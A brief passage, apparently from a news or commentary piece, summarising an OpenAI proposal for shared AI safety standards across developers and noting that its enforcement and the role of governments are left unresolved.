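OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to less careful ones, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. This would work only if every developer had to comply, but the proposal leaves open how to enforce the levels and what role governments would play.
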